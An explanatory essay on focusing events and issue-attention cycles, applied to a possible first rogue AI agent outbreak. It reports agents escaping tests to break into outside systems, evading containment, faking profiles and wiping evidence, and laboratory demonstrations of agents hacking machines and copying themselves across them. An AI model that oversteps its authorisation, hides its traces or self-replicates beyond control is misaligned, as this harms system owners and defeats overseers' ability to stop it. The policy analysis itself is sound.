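# Focusing events, issue-attention cycles and what makes a technology incident change policy: the case of a first rogue AI agent outbreak

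## What a focusing event is, and what would count as an AI agent outbreak

A focusing event is a sudden, uncommon and harmful event that draws the attention of officials and the public to a problem at the same time. The term comes from political science, where most researchers work from Thomas Birkland's definition. Oil spills and reactor accidents are common examples. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled 10 million gallons of crude oil. The Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. It phased in double hulls for tankers, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of such events from the history of technology.

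Many other events fill the news without changing the law, and nobody can tell on the day an event happens whether it will change the law. Political scientists therefore call an event with the right features a potential focusing event until they know whether it changed an agenda. The agenda is the set of problems that officials are giving serious attention to at a given time.

People have long asked why some of these events lead to reform and others do not. The question became a practical one for AI in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where much of the AI industry shares models and data. Nobody had ordered the attack and it injured no one, but worse incidents are easy to imagine. How governments would respond to a worse one depends partly on what kind of incident it is. The answer also depends on what counts as a response.

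### The ladder from attention to enforcement

A long way separates a headline from a working rule. Five steps mark it out:

1. News attention. Newspapers, broadcasters and social media cover the event.
2. A place on the agenda. Officials spend their own time on the problem, in hearings, inquiries or negotiations.
3. A bill introduced. A legislator puts a remedy into legal form, or a regulator publishes a draft rule.
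4. A law or binding rule adopted. The remedy now has legal force. A programme with money behind it belongs on this step too.
5. The rule enforced. Some authority inspects, collects the reports it is owed and penalises those who do not comply.

Policy change starts when a measure is adopted, so a hearing, a president's statement, a company's pledge or an introduced bill does not count, however much attention it gets.

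Most disputes about whether an event "worked" come from people looking at different steps. Two medical scandals in the AI Impacts catalogue illustrate this. In 1964 the public learned that researchers in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. Congressional hearings and lawsuits followed, and more research hospitals set up review committees, but the National Institutes of Health avoided responsibility. In 1972 the public learned of the Tuskegee study, whose researchers had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The scandal contributed to the National Research Act of 1974, which led to review boards at every institution that takes federal money for research on people. Both scandals worked if the test is whether hearings were held, but only Tuskegee did if the test is whether a statute was passed.

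The same slippage occurs in writing about AI. In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which names loss of control over an AI system as something the Department of Energy may need to evaluate. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, read this as a sign that policymakers now see a genuine national security concern. It is a sign that two senators do, but a bill has no legal force unless it is enacted.

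Governments can also reverse a policy change. Japan shut down all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and later restarted some of them, so whether Fukushima changed policy depends on the year you assess it as well as on which step of policy change you count.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that someone has connected to tools and given a goal. It has three parts: the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its output), a harness (a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results), and a prompt that states the task. The model reads each result before writing the next command, and this continues until the task is finished or somebody stops the process. In many set-ups no person approves the individual steps. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe agents completing tasks that would take a human hours, days or even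 weeks.

A rogue AI agent outbreak is an episode in which AI agents act on outside systems without authorisation and beyond their operator's control. In the strong form, the agents also keep themselves running and spread. "Rogue" here implies nothing about motive. News coverage in 2026 used the word for three rather different things: escapes from tests, attacks that humans ran with the help of agents, and self-sustaining populations of agents.

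### Escapes from tests

In a test escape, a company or testing body gives agents a task in an environment that is supposed to be closed, the agents reach real systems outside it, and the people in charge shut the activity down. Many such escapes were on record by December 2026. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* covers acknowledged cases at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic and distinguishes them by cause. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions meant to contain them, while the other three companies traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments that had been left connected to the internet. By late September, OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 outside organisations that its models might have affected them.

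Government testers had the same trouble. Fortune (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes a case outside the US and UK, in which a fleet of agents on Tencent's cloud probed protected systems at a mapping service to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. Tencent said the activity came from evaluations of other firms' models. The researchers who found the fleet saw no sign that it had got into private systems.

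Containment was sometimes slow in these cases. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice anything unusual until 19 July, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Still, the company could end the episode by stopping its test.

### Misuse by human attackers

Here the agents do roughly what their operators want, and the operators are criminals or spies. Such attacks have also been documented, and Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* calls them much more common than attacks without a human mastermind. In November 2026 Google's threat researchers reported finding an unsecured server with software that analyzed newly published security fixes, identified the flaws behind them and launched attacks by itself. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*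 adds that Google had confirmed the use of two freely available attack frameworks against live targets.

One case is borderline. The security firm Symantec used a decoy server to catch an agent whose makers had authorised it to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The agent looked for other people's exposed AI systems and used them for its own work. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (2026) reports that Symantec saw in it "a design meant to sustain itself", since each break-in could supply the resources for the next. But Symantec did not report how many victims the agent had compromised, so outsiders can't tell whether the design worked. On the public evidence, this was misuse. It would have become something other than misuse if the agent had kept sustaining itself after its makers lost interest or could no longer stop it.

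### A population that keeps itself running

Specialists call the remaining possibility *rogue replication*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one or a few agents that can copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, creating a population that keeps running after its original task ends, without anyone's authorisation. Unlike in a test escape, defenders cannot just switch off a single machine and have to find and disable every copy.

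No confirmed case had become public by early December 2026. On 9 October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that breaking into systems and breaking out of containment had already happened, but that full escape was still hypothetical. His running example was the Hugging Face attack. Some people thought the outages that hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November might be a case, and the US Homeland Security Secretary repeated on television a contact's guess that superintelligence was behind them. Investigators found ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug, and IBTimes UK reports no evidence of malicious activity. A case could still have gone unnoticed. Outsiders discovered the Tencent fleet, and they think there are more fleets that nobody has noticed.

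What does exist is a set of laboratory demonstrations. The most complete comes from Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave an agent one prompt on one rented machine. The agent broke into a second machine, copied its own weights, harness and prompt there, and started the copy, which did the same to a third machine, and that copy to a fourth. The machines stood on three continents, the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human stepped in after the first prompt. In a simpler one-step version Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, had managed 6%. (Neither could copy its own weights, which Anthropic keeps, so each installed a freely available model instead.)

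These figures measure capability under favourable conditions. The researchers told the agents to replicate, and each target had one easily exploited flaw and no defences. The experiment did not test whether an agent would do any of this without being told to.

Anthropic published a related study on 12 October. Its researchers ran a small model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, and in a simplified experiment another model completed a full cycle of spreading between test machines. UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) reports Anthropic's forecast that small models could do as much by the end of 2026 if trends hold. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who studied the 2016 Mirai botnet (a network of hijacked household devices), said that he expects self-replicating models to arrive, but that Anthropic had used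 an emulated network with a trivial way in. The chief executive of a testing firm told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. The experts Engadget quotes agree that it has not happened yet, but disagree about the timing and how new the threat is.

An outbreak could also fall outside the legal definitions of an "incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident requires actual harm: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, whose definition New York has adopted, covers loss of control of a frontier model only where it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its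 developer to get round monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. On a plain reading, agents that spread quietly across other people's servers and hurt nobody would fall outside the loss-of-control clause, though the deception clause might cover them.

### Warning shots, and the terms that compete with them

In AI debate a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes people take a larger AI risk seriously. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* quotes OpenAI calling the July attack "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world". According to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, OpenAI concluded that capable agents can find and exploit weaknesses across connected systems when safeguards are insufficient.

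We judge a focusing event by its effect on agendas and a warning shot by what people can learn from it about a larger future risk, so an event can be one without being the other. The Exxon Valdez spill changed the law on oil tankers but did not point to a greater catastrophe. A laboratory result can alarm the few hundred people who understand it while legislatures ignore it. People can also disagree about whether there is anything to learn from an event. An engineer who thinks that OpenAI ran a badly isolated test, and has since isolated it properly, will not see the incident as a warning shot.

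AI Impacts collects several neighbouring terms and notes that people use them inconsistently. It defines a warning shot much more strictly than current usage does, as a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction by making people worry about the next one. The events of July 2026 fall far short of that. They would count as a warning sign, which is any event that raises concern about a category of existential risk, whether or not it does much damage. A fire alarm, a term AI Impacts takes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, creates common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable, meaning that each person sees that everyone else has heard the alarm too. A trigger event, a term from the theory of protest, is a shocking, highly publicised incident that vividly shows the public a social problem. Of these, the trigger event is closest to the political scientists'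 focusing event, though it concerns protesters more than officials.

### Five features

Five features of an incident come up repeatedly as reasons why one event leads to reform and another does not:

- Identifiable victims: the harm falls on particular people whom the public can know by name and face, and not only on a number.
- Vivid harm: people can picture the damage without having it explained to them.
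- Clear blame: there is a convincing account of who or what caused the harm, and so of who ought to pay or change.
- Ready-made proposals: somebody has already worked out a remedy and is in a position to promote it when the event comes.
- Novelty: people have not met this kind of event before, and take it as a sign of further and worse harm, whatever damage it did itself.

The proposals have to exist before the event, and they are the only item on the list that people can prepare in advance. The parties fight over blame afterwards, and with AI agents that fight has begun over vocabulary. One critic quoted by Fortune objected to talk of agents "going rogue" because, in Anthropic's case, they had done exactly what humans told them to do. The columnist in Mint similarly complains that ascribing human motives to software shifts responsibility away from the people who build and deploy it. Rowan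 Howard-Jones, one of the researchers on the Tencent case, does use "rogue", roughly to mean an agent that acts outside the bounds of its task. She said that if she asked an agent for her bank balance and forgot to give it her login details, it should not respond by hacking into the bank.

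## How a sudden event is supposed to lead to policy change

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy to try to explain why some subjects reached the top of the government's agenda while others waited for years. The book explains why ready-made proposals matter, and most later work on focusing events, including Thomas Birkland's, starts from it.

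### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon built on the 1972 "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, which describes organisations as places where problems, solutions and decision-makers come and go independently and meet partly by chance. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a Brookings Institution review of this literature, explains that Kingdon grouped these elements into three streams.

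The problem stream consists of the conditions that people want government to deal with. Officials notice them through indicators (statistics such as the unemployment rate), feedback on existing programmes, or a sudden event. In the policy stream, civil servants, academics and lobbyists work out proposals, often long before anybody in power wants one. The politics stream consists of elections, the balance of parties, pressure from interest groups and politicians' sense of the national mood.

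The streams develop mostly independently of one another. A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, an available proposal and favourable politics coincide. Even then, a policy entrepreneur, meaning a person or group with a proposal ready, has to persuade officials that the proposal addresses the problem now getting attention. A disaster directly affects only the problem stream, so someone still has to have a bill ready and find the votes for it.

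Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, for example, within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The political right had wanted most of its provisions for years, according to *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019). The commission that investigated the attacks was created more than a year after them, so the law was in place well before the commission could establish what had gone wrong.

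The remedy therefore need not match the cause. The hijackers had carried weapons through airport checkpoints and got through cockpit doors that did not lock. Congress addressed both weaknesses, but advocates also used the moment to push for better bomb detectors and tighter controls on airport staff, which people in aviation security had discussed for years. Birkland now thinks that the first weeks after an event bring many explanations and favored solutions, and that the range narrows only later, as people learn which ideas are unaffordable, unconstitutional or short of votes. He once assumed that an event narrows debate to its real causes.

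Kingdon also thought an event seldom has much effect by itself. It needs what he called an accompaniment, either a concern that people already half hold or other events like it. A second crash can make what looked like a fluke look like a trend. The transport specialists he interviewed mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego late in 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago a few months later.

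If self-copying agents spread across rented servers and the story broke, officials would recognise a problem within days. A proposal already exists in the bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, but the outbreak might not change the politics. How people talk about it could also matter. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media led congressional attention only when people were discussing AI's economic side, not its ethics. An outbreak described as a cost to business may therefore get further in Congress than one described as a moral failure, though this extrapolates from ordinary times to a crisis.

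In 2015, Nicole Herweg and colleagues proposed dividing Kingdon's window in two. An agenda window opens when someone attaches a proposal to a problem, and a decision window opens when there is a chance of getting the proposal adopted. The number of seats each party holds and who has veto power matter most in the decision window. An event can easily open one window without the other. If only the agenda window opens, legislators may hold hearings and introduce several bills without passing any.

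### Birkland's definition, part by part

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely. It covered disasters, symbols that catch on (the CAT scanner, for instance, came to stand for the rising cost of medicine) and even the personal experiences of officials. Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, kept only events that happen at a particular time and place. His definition has five parts. A potential focusing event:

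1. is sudden;
2. is relatively uncommon;
3. does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come;
4. does or threatens that harm mainly in one definable area or community of interest;
5. becomes known to officials and the public at virtually the same time.

An outbreak of AI agents could spread suddenly, as the laboratory demonstration by Air and colleagues suggests. But specialists have been expecting something like it, and researchers disagree about whether that matters. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a paper on COVID-19 that Birkland co-wrote, counts it against the pandemic that experts had foreseen it. Birkland's 2019 paper sets a lower bar, requiring only that the time and place of the event surprise elected officials, general reporters and the public. The lower bar seems better, because seismologists expect earthquakes in California and people still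 consider them sudden.

A first self-sustaining outbreak would be uncommon by definition, but the public might group it with the many test escapes of 2026. Birkland suspects that events stop focusing attention once they become frequent. However, DeLeo and colleagues cite research by O'Donovan (2017) suggesting that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, and that windows open as experience of a problem accumulates. Both could be true, since a run of similar incidents may slowly convince officials even as newspaper readers lose interest.

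The wording on harm is broad enough to include agents that have damaged nothing yet but reveal worse to come. In practice, somebody has to argue that the harm could happen, whereas anyone can see oil on a beach. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did no visible damage, and the industry told Congress that its safety systems had worked. A developer that shut its agents down could make the same claim.

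A rogue agent outbreak fits the definition of a focusing event least well on the requirement that harm be concentrated. Flying is safer than driving, but a plane crash kills many people in one place at one moment, and crashes lead to far more political activity than the larger number of deaths scattered along the roads. Agents that stole a little computing power from each of ten thousand owners in forty countries would do scattered harm. The July 2026 attack was concentrated because it struck one company, and Birkland allows an organisation to count as a place. An outbreak could also meet the requirement if the copies gathered in one sector, such as hospitals, whose managers already know each other and have an association to complain through.

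Officials and the public are unlikely to find out about an outbreak at the same time, whether the developer or someone else discovers it first. A developer holds its own logs and may learn of an outbreak weeks before anyone else. If nobody has been hurt, the incident laws that Sidhu and colleagues compared might not require it to tell the authorities. The developer may also find out late, as OpenAI did in July, or outsiders may find the agents first, as they did on Tencent's cloud.

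A company that learns of an incident before the public does has an advantage in explaining it. After an earthquake, everyone begins explaining at the same time. A company that has known about an incident for three weeks can announce it, give its cause and propose its own remedy in a single statement, and critics then have to argue with an account that is already in the headlines. Still, the requirement that everyone learn of an event at the same time can be applied too strictly. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 does not meet it, partly because public health officials knew of the virus about a week before the general public did. Almost any software incident would fail by that standard, because companies usually investigate a breach before they announce it.

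### Why governments ignore warnings and then overreact

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why most policies hardly change for decades while a few change abruptly. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology.

The explanation begins with the scarcity of attention. Governments deal with thousands of subjects at once by leaving nearly all of them to small groups of specialists. Presidents, ministers and full legislatures can take up only a few at a time. In *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on the theory, Cairney (2011) illustrates this by saying that to focus on one issue is to ignore 99 others.

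A policy monopoly may form among the specialists. It consists of an institution that controls who takes part in decisions and a supporting idea that makes the arrangement look sensible. Members keep outsiders away by presenting the subject as technical, dull or already solved. American pesticide policy worked like this in the first half of the twentieth century. The Department of Agriculture, the chemical industry and the agriculture committees of Congress ran it, and the supporting idea was that chemistry would feed the world. In 1957, two large insect eradication campaigns failed disastrously. In 1959, the Food and Drug Administration banned the sale of a crop tainted with pesticide residue. Journalists and members of Congress began to ask about health and wildlife instead of harvests. Environmental groups took their case to courts, other committees and state agencies, a tactic that Baumgartner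 and Jones call venue shopping. Pesticide regulation had increased sharply by the late 1960s.

Once people saw pesticides as a health question, health officials had a reason to get involved, and they raised further health questions, which reinforced the new view. Before that, warnings had gone to the people who had most reason to treat them as routine, so policy fell further behind. When officials higher up finally looked, they had years of catching up to do, and they gave new weight to information that had been available all along. Jones and Baumgartner call this pattern disproportionate information processing.

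Jones and Baumgartner looked for evidence of this in US federal budgets from 1947 to 2003. If spending changed only by ordinary adjustments, the yearly percentage changes across programme areas should form roughly a bell curve, with perhaps 15 to 20 outliers among about 3,300 changes. Jones and Baumgartner counted 75 rises of more than 160%, while most changes were very small. Researchers later found the same shape in the UK, Canada, France, Germany, Belgium and Denmark. The shape fits the theory but does not prove it, since wars and programmes that start from almost nothing also produce very large jumps. Cairney adds that the pattern is more extreme for budgets than for the early stages of policymaking. A government faces far more resistance when it tries to move money than a committee does when it takes up a new subject.

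This theory is a reason to be careful about crediting events with policy change. Baumgartner and Jones found that the policy monopoly over American nuclear power had collapsed by 1974, five years before Three Mile Island.

Google, Meta and Anthropic attributed their 2026 test escapes to misconfigured test environments. That explanation may well be accurate, but it is also the kind of technical description that leaves a subject to specialists. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, officials will tend to discount such incidents one by one, and their eventual response may be out of proportion to the incident that triggers it. The theory can't predict which incident that will be.

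### Who is ready to use the event

Birkland argued in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) that what follows an event depends in important ways on both the type of event and how the policy community is organised. By policy community he means the groups, officials and experts who work on a subject. (British writers often use the term for a closed circle, closer to a policy monopoly.) In *Lessons of Disaster*, he later named the conditions for turning awareness into policy: media attention, a problem that matters to a large part of the public, advocacy groups that already work on it, and ideas that already exist. Only the first two have much to do with the event. He has since acknowledged, in *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, that his original models looked at the attributes of events and left out the state of the policy and politics streams.

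An organised community also includes people who oppose any policy change. Their task is easier because they can call for calm and wait for attention to fade, while reformers have to act before the policy window closes. Attention reliably fades, according to Anthony Downs's account of the issue-attention cycle. The National Rifle Association and its allies have used this tactic after school shootings, arguing that it is wrong to exploit a tragedy and unwise to legislate in haste.

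School shootings also show that little of what people debate after an event may become law. After the Columbine High School killings in 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, music, parents and underfunded schools. At the federal level, the results were harsher penalties and more money for school security and violence prevention. Birkland attributes this to limits on what Congress could do, since the Constitution protects violent entertainment, local authorities run the schools, and the gun lobby had blocked gun control. School shootings get more attention than almost any other issue, so a lack of attention does not explain the narrow response.

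In AI, the companies are among the best-organised members of the policy community. According to Signé, Khanal and colleagues (2025) argue that large technology firms have become "super policy entrepreneurs" that promote some problems over others, offer their own products as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. After an outbreak, the firm whose agents caused it would therefore have unusual influence over how people interpreted it. Reform would still be possible, since a company may want regulation that binds its competitors too, or that it already complies with. But whatever passes is more likely to be acceptable to the larger firms.

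### The charge of circularity

Critics object that writers tend to call something a focusing event after it has changed policy, and then use that label to explain the change. Explanations based on policy windows have the same problem, because often the only evidence that a window was open is that a law passed. Birkland concedes that his own theory is "entirely retrodictive", meaning that researchers can tell how much an event focused attention only by watching what happened afterwards. He also admits that scholars like to study fields prone to disaster, and so may be choosing their cases by the outcome. Researchers apply the label readily. DeLeo and colleagues found scores of academic publications that called COVID-19 a focusing event while the pandemic was still going on.

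Researchers study "potential" focusing events so that the claim that an event mattered isn't true by definition. They fix the defining features in advance, list every event that has them, regardless of its effects, and only then count the hearings, bills and news stories that followed. A listed event can therefore turn out to have changed nothing. Birkland looks for effects in the two years after an event. Under this approach, anyone could have listed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, and would judge its effects in July 2028.

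This deals with the circular label but leaves two weaknesses. The definition is so loose that a writer could find "the possibility of greater harm" in almost any bad news. A list of candidates also does not explain why some succeed. To explain that, researchers have to measure the other streams beforehand as well. Signé describes an attempt by Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) to make such measurement possible. Their indicators include whether a proposal is technically feasible and affordable, whether the governing party "owns" the issue in voters' minds, and how much organised opposition there is. A researcher could score all of these for AI legislation today, before any outbreak, and later check the resulting prediction against what happened.

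### Crises that do not end

A population of agents that nobody can shut down might last for months, whereas an earthquake is over in a minute or so. The most useful comparison is therefore COVID-19, which forced Birkland and his co-authors to revise the concept of a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues checked the pandemic against the 1997 definition, by which it was a poor candidate. It was harmful and relatively rare, but it was not sudden for US policymakers, who had weeks of notice from Wuhan. It also struck the whole world, and officials knew of it before the public did.

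Yet COVID-19 pushed everything else off the agenda. The researchers compared disease outbreaks between 1995 and 2020 and estimated that each additional 1.7 million COVID-19 cases was associated with nearly 70% more entries in the Congressional Record and over 300% more stories in the *New York Times*. These percentages are probably too low because they come from reading the model's coefficients directly as percentages. In a model of this type, the same coefficients normally correspond to a doubling of the entries and a thirtyfold rise in the stories. Both sets of estimates are imprecise because they rest on only nine months of pandemic data, but congressional attention and news coverage clearly rose with case numbers.

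Between March and August 2020, Congress enacted eleven laws in response to the pandemic, including a relief package worth about $2 trillion. These laws changed policy, but they paid for relief, testing and treatment, or loosened the rules of existing programmes, and none aimed to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that a legislature in the middle of a crisis is too busy dealing with its effects to study its causes. They predicted deeper reform once the pandemic receded.

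They then proposed that crises differ in how fast cases build up and how long the event lasts. Their own examples come mostly from disease. The agent counterparts in the last column below are guesses by analogy.

| Build-up and duration | Example | Usual response | Possible agent counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and short | Small Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s | Little attention from US policymakers | A minor test escape that hurts nobody |
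| Slow and long | Avian influenza | Preparation for something worse | Copies that spread to a few machines a week |
| Fast and short | SARS in 2003; most natural disasters | A burst of attention, then small adjustments | The July 2026 attack |
| Fast and long | COVID-19 | Several policy windows, used mainly for relief | Agents that spread widely and survive attempts to remove them |

The July attack resembles an earthquake, at least in its timing, while a lingering population of rogue agents would be more like a disease. A long crisis gives reformers more than one chance to change policy, so a group that was unprepared in the first month can be ready by the sixth. But governments may spend those months compensating victims and cleaning servers without changing the rules for developers.

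Whether a rogue agent outbreak would more closely resemble COVID-19 or avian influenza depends partly on whether anyone is counting cases. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities published case numbers, and public attention focused on milestones such as 100,000 cases, a million cases and 100,000 deaths. No authority publishes a count of rogue agents, and copies that are good at evading shutdown would also be hard to count. An outbreak could therefore grow fast and still look slow to those responsible for responding. In that case, the nearest precedent would be avian influenza, which spread among people so slowly that US policymakers had time to review emergency management and vaccine liability. Those policymakers, however, had World Health Organization case reports to work from.

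## Why public attention fades, and how fast

Reformers hurry after a disaster because they expect the public to lose interest. *Up and down with ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, gave the best-known explanation of why it does. American concern about the environment had surged in the previous few years, much faster than the environment had changed, and Downs wanted to know how long the concern would last. He concluded that most "crises" in American domestic life reflect a regular cycle of rising public interest and then boredom more than real conditions.

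### The five stages

Downs called this the issue-attention cycle. The stages vary in length but almost always come in the same order:

1. Pre-problem. The bad condition exists, and some experts or interest groups are alarmed by it, but few other people have noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than they are by the time the public takes an interest.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967, make the public aware of the problem. People are frightened, but also confident that somebody can solve it soon.
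3. Realising the cost. People learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and some sacrifice, often because the problem comes from something that benefits millions. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, and people keep buying cars.
4. Gradual decline of interest. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it, and some are bored. By this time another problem has usually reached stage two.
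5. Post-problem. The problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

In stage two, the public's confidence matters as much as its alarm. Downs traced that confidence to the pressure on American politicians to claim that they can solve every problem, and to a national habit of assuming that problems can be solved without changing society itself. People who expected a quick solution are then disappointed when they learn what solving the problem would require.

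### Whether rogue agents would follow the cycle

Some problems never go through the cycle. Downs thought that those which do have three characteristics, at least to some degree.

For a problem to go through Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle, most people must suffer from it much less than some minority does. Downs had in mind poverty, crime and unemployment, each of which usually affected less than 15% of Americans. An outbreak of agents that stole computing power from server owners would easily meet this condition, since nearly everyone else could ignore it, but an outbreak that stopped card payments or flights for weeks would not.

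The arrangements that cause the suffering must also benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Downs's example was a rule against spending fuel tax on public transport, which suited car owners and the highway lobby. With AI agents, customers pay for the ability to work for hours without supervision, and the same ability makes an agent dangerous when it goes wrong. The companies that sell agents are also powerful. But Downs allowed that technology can sometimes remove a problem without anyone giving up anything but money. Better isolation of test environments might do that for test escapes, but it would do little about copies already running on rented machines around the world. To find those, cloud companies might have to check their customers much more closely, which would burden both.

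Finally, the problem must not be exciting in itself, or must have stopped being exciting. Rogue agents may well fail this condition. Machines that escape their makers are common in films, and TechRadar used the phrase "Skynet mode" in a headline about an agent, relying on readers to know The Terminator. If the subject stays dramatic, public interest could last longer than the theory predicts.

There are reasons to doubt that a first rogue AI agent outbreak would hold the public's attention. In Downs's account, Americans paid attention to the causes of the riots while television showed rioting every night, and lost interest when the riots stopped or coverage thinned out. Software that copies itself between servers gives broadcasters little to film. Interest in AI is also uneven. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news, cites research showing that English-language coverage of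 generative AI spiked around breakthroughs and policy debates.

New incidents could keep a rogue agent outbreak in the news. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), wrote that journalists move on to fresher stories unless new events keep them interested. Rogue agents would probably cause more incidents, as they did through much of 2026, though a tenth test escape is less newsworthy than the first. Hayes also observed that journalists find it hard to make a compelling story out of consensus. A safety bill with sponsors from both parties, like that of Hawley and Blumenthal, may be more likely to pass but get less coverage.

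A quiet outbreak would therefore meet the first two conditions but might fail the third. A very disruptive one would also fail the first, so nobody should expect the public to lose interest as it usually does.

### Tests of the cycle

Downs based his stages on observation, without measuring anything, but the rise and fall he described is easy to confirm. Salon (2010) compared *New York Times* stories about Hurricane Katrina, the 2004 tsunami and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, and found that coverage rose and fell within 90 days of each. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of news about measles in Bangladesh, cites similar results for disease outbreaks, where the number of stories jumps at the start and reporters focus more on severity as the consequences accumulate.

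Companies' public statements follow the same pattern. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) tracked statements on nine issues and found that their number jumped in the month an issue peaked in the news or in Google searches, then gradually declined. If AI companies behave the same way after an outbreak, they will make most of their promises while public attention is highest, and outsiders will need to check on those promises after it has faded.

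The claim that attention settles at a higher level than before is harder to test. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for evidence in the structure of the US government. They counted 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area and decade. A new agency often needs a law, and always needs staff and a budget, so these counts track policy change much more closely than a count of headlines does.

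Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Environmental policy was the most concentrated, with 67% of its changes in the 1970s. Peters and Hogwood report that in areas that peaked in the middle of the period, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

That figure is weaker than it looks. One of the five areas behind it is education, which peaked in the 1970s, the last decade covered, so there is no later period to measure. It also leaves out housing, which peaked in the 1940s. Average yearly activity, calculated from the published counts, was higher after the peak in defence, international affairs and welfare, but lower in housing and transportation. The Cold War probably explains much of the rise in defence. Downs wrote that problems which have been through the cycle "almost always" get more attention than those the public has yet to discover, but these data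 support something closer to "often".

Peters and Hogwood do show that governments keep reworking the organisations they create. Franklin Roosevelt's administration created many commerce and labour agencies in the 1930s. Replacements of one organisation by another made up 38% of all organisational changes in that area during the 1930s and 76% during the 1940s. Among the reasons they give is that governments that do a lot quickly make mistakes they later have to correct. An AI agency created in the month after an outbreak might therefore survive for decades, but probably not in its original form.

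Peters and Hogwood also compared their counts with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern. In four it peaked a decade later, and in one, welfare, it peaked earlier. This fits the idea that governments respond to the public, but a decade is a very coarse unit, and an agency created nine years after the public lost interest could still count as simultaneous.

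Some problems do not fit the cycle. Peters and Hogwood point out that the Second World War could not fade away as people grew tired of it, and expect other crises driven by outside events to depart from the pattern too. Agents that were still spreading and doing damage would be a crisis of this kind, but the public could lose interest once defenders had contained them.

### How quickly attention decays

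Downs did not say how fast interest falls, but researchers can now measure at least part of the decline because websites record what people look up each day.

Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, used views of English Wikipedia articles about earthquakes, air accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people. They followed each article for 300 days and fitted this formula:

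S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

S(t) is the number of views t days after the peak, as a share of the views at the peak. The first term stands for readers with a temporary interest, whose views fall by the same proportion every day. The second stands for readers with a longer interest, whose views fall more and more slowly. C₁ and C₂ set how much each group contributes.

The typical value of β was about 0.4 a day, so views from the first group halved about every 1.7 days. The typical value of α was about 0.3, so views from the second group halved only when the time since the peak grew about tenfold, for example from day 10 to day 100. The second group became the larger one after 10 or 11 days, with little difference between the five kinds of event.

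Other formulas fitted the data almost as well, so the division of readers into two groups is convenient but may not be real. Igarashi and colleagues also excluded events whose page views peaked five or more days after the event, so their results may not apply to an outbreak that begins quietly and becomes known weeks later.

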